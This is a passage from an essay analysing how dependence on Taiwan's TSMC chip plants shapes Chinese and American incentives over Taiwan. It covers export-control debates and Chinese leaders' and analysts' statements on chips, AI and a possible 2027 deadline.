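The plants take years to build, and TSMC publishes many of the dates. If Beijing thought its chance to slow American AI would disappear around 2030, it might prefer to attack sooner. The dangerous point is the middle row of the table, when China has reduced its dependence and America has not. Suppose w is 0.5 and an attack would gain Beijing 5 units before counting any effect from chips. Beijing would gain 5 by attacking now and lose 5 by attacking after the American plants opened. Japan acted on similar logic in 1941 as its oil ran down, although Beijing's reason to hurry would be America's falling dependence on Taiwan rather than a growing need of its own.

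Beijing can just as easily have reason to wait. If w is zero and an attack would gain it 35 before counting chips, Beijing would lose 5 by attacking now but gain 5 by attacking later, once Washington had less reason to intervene.

Beijing seems more likely to wait than to attack early. To attack early, it would have to believe that AI will decide the balance of power and that a cut-off would work, and accept a war whose timing was set as much by America as by itself. Waiting requires much less, and in the meantime China's chip industry improves, the PLA keeps growing, and American interest in Taiwan may fade. Waiting would be less attractive if Taiwan's defences were improving faster, or if Beijing feared that the island was slipping away for political reasons.

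Washington and TSMC can also shorten the period of greatest temptation. The obvious first step is to expand packaging in the United States, because without it American fabs would add almost nothing to the supply of AI processors in a war. If Arizona could make wafers for 30 percent of American demand but package only enough for 5 percent, a cut-off would leave American companies with 5 percent. Expanding packaging to 30 percent would give them six times as many chips without a new fab. Stockpiling memory would also help, since it comes mainly from South Korea, which might be drawn into the war.

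### Whether to sell China the chips

If China's falling dependence on Taiwanese chips weakens deterrence, Washington could try to reverse the decline. Thompson would let Nvidia sell to China and let Huawei and other Chinese companies have TSMC make the chips they design. He would also ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. China would then have good chips but little prospect of making them itself, so a war that stopped TSMC would hurt China's AI industry as well as America's.

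Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks selling advanced chips to China is a terrible mistake, and in January 2026 he called the decision to allow H200 sales "crazy." He had explained why a year earlier in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He expected AI systems to surpass nearly all humans at nearly everything within a few years, and thought chips would largely determine whether China had such systems too. If only the United States and its allies had them, he argued, they might be able to use them to extend their lead for a long time.

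Amodei's goal, a lasting American lead, is close to the situation Thompson considers most dangerous. Amodei could answer that controls also limit what China would gain by destroying the fabs. In the earlier compute example, China started with 10 units against America's 100, and a two-year cut-off reduced the American advantage to 3.25 to 1. If tighter controls left China with only 4 units at the start, the advantage after two years would still be about 8 to 1. China would feel further behind but would have less to gain by striking.

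Thompson's policy has a weakness that an oil embargo doesn't, because chips keep working for years while oil reserves run out. The policy would give China computing power immediately in exchange for leverage that Washington might have later. If Chinese companies bought a million H200s a year for three years, they would still have all three million when a war began and would lose only future deliveries. Losing them would matter a good deal if each generation were much better than the last, but less if progress slowed or American policy kept the best chips back anyway. The H200 was already a generation old when Trump approved it.

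Access to TSMC would make China more dependent than buying finished processors would, because Chinese companies would design their products around TSMC's processes and need years to move them elsewhere. This makes access the stronger deterrent in Thompson's proposal, but it would also do the most to help Huawei compete with Nvidia, and Beijing could refuse it most easily. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. If they bar companies from using foreign foundries, SMIC will keep making Huawei's advanced chips even if the United States and Taiwan both offer to let Huawei use TSMC again.

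## What Chinese leaders and analysts say about chips, AI and Taiwan

Thompson and Amodei disagree partly about how Chinese leaders would react if they fell far behind in AI. Every other argument about deterring or provoking Beijing also depends on what those leaders believe, and very few people are in that group. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Six senior officers sat on the commission with him in 2022, but purges had left only one by late January 2026.

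Xi's words are the most direct evidence of his plans, followed by statements from the departments that carry out his policy. Scholars and company heads may know little about those plans. But Xi has the most reason to choose his words for effect, so an economist's careless remark can occasionally be more informative than one of his speeches.

### Xi on Taiwan and on chips

On 12 November 2026 Xi spoke in Beijing at an event for the 160th anniversary of the birth of Sun Yat-sen, founder of the Republic of China, whom both sides of the strait honour. He called unification an "unwavering historical mission" and said Beijing wanted it to be peaceful, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported that he also offered talks on condition that Taipei accept that Taiwan is part of China.

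Xi did not mention force. He told the party congress in 2022 that China would never promise to renounce it, so he probably left it out because a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and local elections in Taiwan were approaching. In its 2022 white paper, which CSIS has published in translation, the government called unification indispensable to China's "rejuvenation", the party's word for restoring the country to greatness.

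These reasons are political and historical, and they fit the view that Beijing would want Taiwan even if it had no fabs. The absence of chips from the speeches adds little support for that view, because a leader who presents unification as the nation's destiny would be unlikely to say he also wanted Taiwan's chip factories, even if he did.

Xi has said more about dependence on suppliers outside the context of Taiwan. In April 2016 he told a meeting on cybersecurity that relying on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. In an April 2020 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published that autumn, he called for foreign supply chains to depend more on China, so that it could retaliate against countries that cut off its supplies and deter others from trying. Beijing put this into practice in 2025 with what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call unprecedented export controls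 on rare earth metals and magnets.

Xi evidently believes that dependence can restrain a government, which is the basic idea of the silicon shield. But he was talking about trade disputes. He may think a shortage of magnets would make Washington drop a tariff without thinking a shortage of chips would make him give up Taiwan. The same belief could encourage him to try a blockade, if he expected foreign governments to give way once their chips stopped arriving.

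### Official statements about TSMC

On 23 December 2021, China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which manages relations with the island, replied to "Broken Nest", McKinney and Harris's proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip plants. In an article on its website, the office said the pursuit of unification was "definitely not for TSMC", according to Lowyat's *Taiwan should destroy TSMC if China invades US Army paper says*, which credits Nikkei Asia.

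The office explains policy and does not command troops, and it would probably have denied the motive whether or not it was true. For example, an analyst might start with a 20 percent chance that the fabs are an important reason for Beijing to want Taiwan. If Beijing would always deny this when it was false and 90 percent of the time when it was true, the denial should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent.

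The denial is also consistent with most of the silicon shield argument. Beijing could want Taiwan for political reasons and still fear losing its chips, or see working fabs as an added benefit.

Later statements were mostly about American conduct. At a press conference in January 2025, where Elbridge Colby's remarks about destroying TSMC came up, the office's spokesperson, Chen Binhua, said some Americans saw the company as meat on a chopping block, which they would destroy if they couldn't have it, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). Asked a year later about President Lai's hopes for a long-term TSMC presence in the United States, another spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, accused Washington of using tariffs to harm others for its own benefit, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University.

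Beijing would have good reason to complain about fabs leaving Taiwan even if it thought they were worthless. Many Taiwanese are proud of TSMC and worry about losing it, so the complaint may turn them against both Washington and their own government. The complaint alone therefore doesn't show that Beijing wants the fabs to stay where it might one day control them.

### Chen Wenling's remark and other Chinese commentary

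Chen Wenling made the bluntest Chinese statement about taking TSMC. Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. At a forum held by a Renmin University think tank on 30 May 2022, Chen said that if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and "must seize TSMC", according to The Japan Times' *Economist urges China seize TSMC* (2022). A Chinese news site posted the speech about a week later.

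The remark was part of a longer argument about supply chains. According to Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, Chen wanted China to prepare for American containment by identifying advantages that would frighten its opponents, and to slow their efforts to cut it off. Xi had said something similar in 2020, but he did not propose taking a company by force.

Chen's condition weakens the plan. If the West had already imposed sanctions on that scale, ASML and the other foreign toolmakers would probably have stopped servicing Chinese fabs, and they would not service a captured TSMC either. China would seize the plants when it was least able to run them. Chen may have thought China could manage without foreign help, or may not have considered the problem.

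Beijing does not appear to have adopted Chen's proposal to seize the fabs, and its August 2022 white paper promised to protect private property on the island. Chen, a senior economist at a government research group, had no role in military decisions. Still, a public proposal from someone in that position makes it more likely that some people in Beijing find the fabs tempting.

Detailed Chinese studies of the silicon shield are hard to find in translation, so outsiders rely on short commentaries written for a wide audience. One of the more useful is *“焦土拒统”,何其荒唐*, Wang Shushen's reply to "Broken Nest" (2021), which Global Times published two days after the Taiwan Affairs Office's article. Wang studies Taiwan at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. His position required him to condemn the demolition proposal, which he called absurd and evil.

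Wang also said that Taipei was using chips as a bargaining tool to win friends abroad, and that this was one reason some countries in Central and Eastern Europe had become friendlier to it. He accused Americans of spreading the fear that China would control the world's chips after unification, in order to draw other Western countries into the dispute. He therefore took seriously the idea that chips could bring outsiders to Taiwan's side, but he did not say whether he thought this would work in a war.

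Wang read "Broken Nest" as a sign that the United States lacked confidence in its ability to intervene. If Chinese leaders agreed, a threat to destroy the plants might make an attack more attractive. In the earlier example, destroying the plants after a long invasion would worsen Beijing's position by 7.5 units, while American intervention would worsen it by 200. If the threat led Beijing to lower its estimate of the chance of intervention from 50 to 45 percent, its expected loss from intervention would fall by 10 units, more than the 7.5 added by destroying the plants.

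Other Chinese writers focus more on great-power rivalry. One analysis from the Biden years, also translated by CSIS, treats American deterrence in the strait as a tactic in a broader competition with China. If Beijing accepts this view, it may expect the United States to fight for reasons unrelated to Nvidia's supplies. It could then already think intervention likely, and American dependence on Taiwan's chips would raise its estimate less.

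### What the 2027 date means

In October 2020 the Communist Party set a modernisation goal for the PLA to meet by 2027, the PLA's centenary. It did not publicly link the goal to an invasion. The following March Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. People began to call this period the Davidson window.

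In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Beijing has not published such an order, so outsiders know of it only from American intelligence. According to an American official who briefed reporters, Xi told Biden near San Francisco that November that he kept hearing about Chinese plans for military action in 2027 or 2035, and that there were no such plans. Xi had every reason to deny such plans even if they existed.

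American commanders still use 2027 as a planning date. General Ronald Clark, who leads the US Army in the Pacific, told a conference in Honolulu on 27 October 2026 that his command was working towards it. He meant a deadline for American preparations, not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). His troops have been rotating through island chains closer to China with equipment and supplies.

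#### The American intelligence assessment of March 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, said in its annual threat assessment in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It expected them to spend the year creating the conditions for eventual unification without a war. But they publicly insist that national rejuvenation by 2049 requires unification, and the PLA is still preparing to use force if they order it.

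The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the assessment that China is not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 contradicts a common reading of what Burns had said. It does not contradict his own caveat. It is also easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's view than many headlines implied, because an army can prepare for a war that its government has no current plan to start. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported that in late 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027.

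China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment's conclusion about 2027 was faulty. The public version did not explain its reasoning, and it appeared while Trump was taking a softer line towards Beijing, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted. Political pressure could have affected the wording. But the agencies can draw on intercepted communications and human sources that outside scholars lack, so the assessment is probably still the best public evidence about Beijing's intentions.

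The agencies say that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely hard and might well fail, especially if the United States intervened. Suppose Beijing values a successful invasion at 100 units and a failed one at −80, before counting any loss of chips. The table shows how its decision would depend on the chance of success if losing Taiwan's chips subtracted another 50.

| Chance of success | Gain from attacking, before chips | Gain after losing chips | What China does |
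|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | −58 | Holds back, with or without the chips |
| 60% | 28 | −22 | Holds back because of the chips |
| 80% | 64 | 14 | Attacks |

With these numbers, chips change Beijing's decision only if it puts its chance of success between about 44 and 72 percent. If its officials see a high risk of failure, their estimate may still be below that range. The agencies describe the PLA's progress as steady but uneven, so chips may matter more as the PLA improves, then stop mattering once Beijing's estimate passes about 72 percent.

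The agencies say that Beijing will almost certainly weigh the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. These are only examples, and chips are not among them. But elsewhere in their discussion of Taiwan, the agencies treat chips as something that the United States and the world would lose, not as a restraint on China.

Ningrong Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, thinks a government expecting to fight soon would not invest as China has in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. People there expected a war when Liu was growing up in the province, but it now has new railways, industrial parks and a large airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen. Companies there also receive subsidies for hiring young Taiwanese.

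Construction is harder to fake than a speech, so it usefully supplements the official statements. But local officials and companies decide on many of these projects and would not know about a secret war plan. The PLA could also use the airport and railways. The building boom is therefore better evidence that officials and companies in Fujian don't expect a war than that Xi has ruled one out.

### Chip shortages, AGI and an American lead

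Chinese leaders admit that China is short of advanced chips. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, that China must face up to its weaknesses in AI and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. That July Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI faced bottlenecks including a shortage of chips. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

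Li's warning suggests a fear of exclusion, but it is much weaker than saying that the United States might gain a lead China could never close. He was also promoting a new international organisation for AI, so he had a reason to present China as the champion of countries that the United States was leaving out.

Xi's views on AGI are much less clear. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether he and other top leaders believe it is close. They see China concentrating on uses of AI in robotics and other industries, and trying "brain-inspired" approaches alongside large language models. Xi also emphasised applications in his 2025 remarks. A government that expected a single breakthrough to decide the contest would probably put more of its effort into reaching it first, although China could also have a secret programme.

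Some Chinese scientists speak of AGI in strategic terms. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government to pursue AGI with a programme like the one that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu spoke as a member of a national advisory body with no power over policy, and his institute would benefit from such a programme. He also doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, so he may not think the American companies buying most of TSMC's AI chips are on the right path to it.

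Company heads have been franker about chips:

- Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, said in 2024 that nobody would deny China had limited computing power.
- Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime.
- Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the party newspaper *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones. He said China need not worry, because it could make up the difference by connecting many chips together.
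- Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years.

All four had commercial reasons for what they said. A developer that complains about chips may get more from its government, and Huawei wants customers to believe that its processors are good enough. *People's Daily* printed Ren's interview on its front page during US-China trade talks in London, so the interview was probably also a message to Washington that export controls were not working.

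These remarks are good evidence that Chinese developers feel the shortage, but not that China's leaders feel desperate. Lin expected Chinese companies to remain behind for several years, which doesn't mean they would never catch up. His estimate may be out of date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model alarmed Washington and Wall Street when it came out in July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and it has probably made people in Beijing more confident.

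Official plans are even more optimistic. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American intelligence agencies still believe it aims to overtake the United States by then. Leaders who expect to be ahead in 2030 have little reason to start a war over falling behind in AI. But governments often keep public targets they no longer privately believe in, and Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if an American company pulled far ahead.

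### Censorship, propaganda and translation

Censorship removes some of the most informative evidence. The Xiamen paper on governing Taiwan, for example, soon vanished from the Chinese internet. Blanchette and McGregor think the paper briefly exposed a wider debate that outsiders mostly can't see. What remains online is biased towards the official line. Foreign readers may see agreement about the silicon shield only because scholars who concluded that a war would ruin China's electronics industry could not publish.

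Chinese propagandists also choose material for its effect on Taiwanese and American readers. *Taiwan only a dispensable tool for Uncle Sam* (Zhang, 2023), published in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted Congressman Seth Moulton's remark about blowing up TSMC as if he were making the threat himself, when he was describing someone else's idea. An article like this is evidence of what Beijing wants Taiwanese people to think about Washington, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders expect the Americans to bomb the fabs.

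Translation can change how threatening a statement sounds. When Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in May 2026, Army Times' *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (2026) quoted him as saying that conflict would put the whole relationship "in great jeopardy". In a Reuters report carried by The Citizen, *Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict* (2026), he warned that relations could reach "a very dangerous place", which is vaguer. Both versions come from Chinese accounts of a private meeting, and the American summary did not mention Taiwan, so readers have only Beijing's version of what Xi said.

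A Chinese term for AI is ambiguous in a more serious way. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many different tasks. The Politburo may only have wanted Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT, released five months earlier, but an American who reads "AGI" in the translation may think that China's leaders have joined a race to build a machine as capable as a person.

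The largest gap in the public evidence concerns military plans. If the PLA has studied whether to spare TSMC's fabs, capture them or hit them with missiles, it would keep the results secret. Its public silence therefore doesn't indicate whether the fabs are central to its plans or absent from them.

### Which of the necessary beliefs have evidence

The arguments about deterrence and provocation each require Chinese leaders to hold particular beliefs. The public evidence for those beliefs is very uneven.

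| Belief | Argument that needs it | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign chips is dangerous for China | China's own losses deter it | Xi in 2016 and 2025, Li in 2025 | Documented |
| Losing Taiwan's chips would outweigh the gains from a war | China's own losses deter it | No known statement by a leader | Unknown |
| The United States might fight for Taiwan | American intervention deters China | American intelligence | Documented, but indirectly |
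| Chips make the United States more likely to fight | American intervention deters China | Wang's complaint about drawing in other countries | Unknown for leaders |
| Captured fabs would be worth having | Seizure tempts China | Chen in favour, Taiwan Affairs Office denies the motive | Disputed, and unknown for leaders |
| AI matters greatly to national power | The AI race tempts China | Xi's speeches and official plans | Documented |
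| China is losing the AI race for good | The AI race tempts China | Company heads admit a gap, but official plans aim for the lead by 2030 | Contradicted in public, unknown in private |
| Cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI | The AI race tempts China | American analysts make the case, but no known statement by a Chinese leader | Unknown |
| China must attack by 2027 | A fixed deadline makes war likely soon | American intelligence says there is no such plan | Contradicted |

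Both supporters and critics of the silicon shield already accept most of the documented Chinese beliefs. They disagree about trade-offs, such as whether Xi would give up unification to keep China's chip supply. A leader has no reason to answer such a question in public, because an honest answer would reveal to Taipei and Washington exactly how much pressure he could withstand.

Some of the missing beliefs might show up in what Beijing does. If Chinese leaders thought losing chip supplies was a serious obstacle to war, they would want phone and computer makers to stockpile far more chips before an attack, and foreign suppliers would notice the orders. The proposed ban on using foreign foundries would also reduce those losses, but Beijing has other reasons for it. A fear of losing the AI race for good would be harder to detect. The first sign might be that officials talk less about catching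 up with the United States and more about preventing it from gaining an advantage that would threaten the party's survival.
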